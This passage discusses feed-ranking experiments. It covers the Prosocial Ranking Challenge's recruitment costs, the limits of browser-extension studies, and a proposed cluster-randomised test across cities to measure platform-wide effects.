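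Cost partly explains the gap. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge contacted more than 250,000 people to get its sample and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, mostly with American market research firms. An extension for desktop browsers would also reach only an unusual minority in countries where most people go online by phone.

No experiment has tested what would happen if a whole platform changed its standard. When an extension calms one person's feed, her friends go on sharing the same angry posts. A platform-wide change would calm their feeds too, and the Challenge predicts that calmer users would share calmer posts, in addition to any change in what politicians and journalists write. But users who found the new feed dull could also move their arguments to other platforms.

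A platform could test a new ranking by randomly assigning whole regions instead of individuals. It might introduce the ranking in 20 of 40 cities that have little contact with one another, leave it in place for a year, and then compare what people write and how they feel in the two groups of cities. Some posts would cross between cities and make the comparison less clear, and 40 cities would give a less precise answer than thousands of separate users. Researchers can't run this test with a browser extension, so they would need the platform's cooperation or a regulator with the power to order it.
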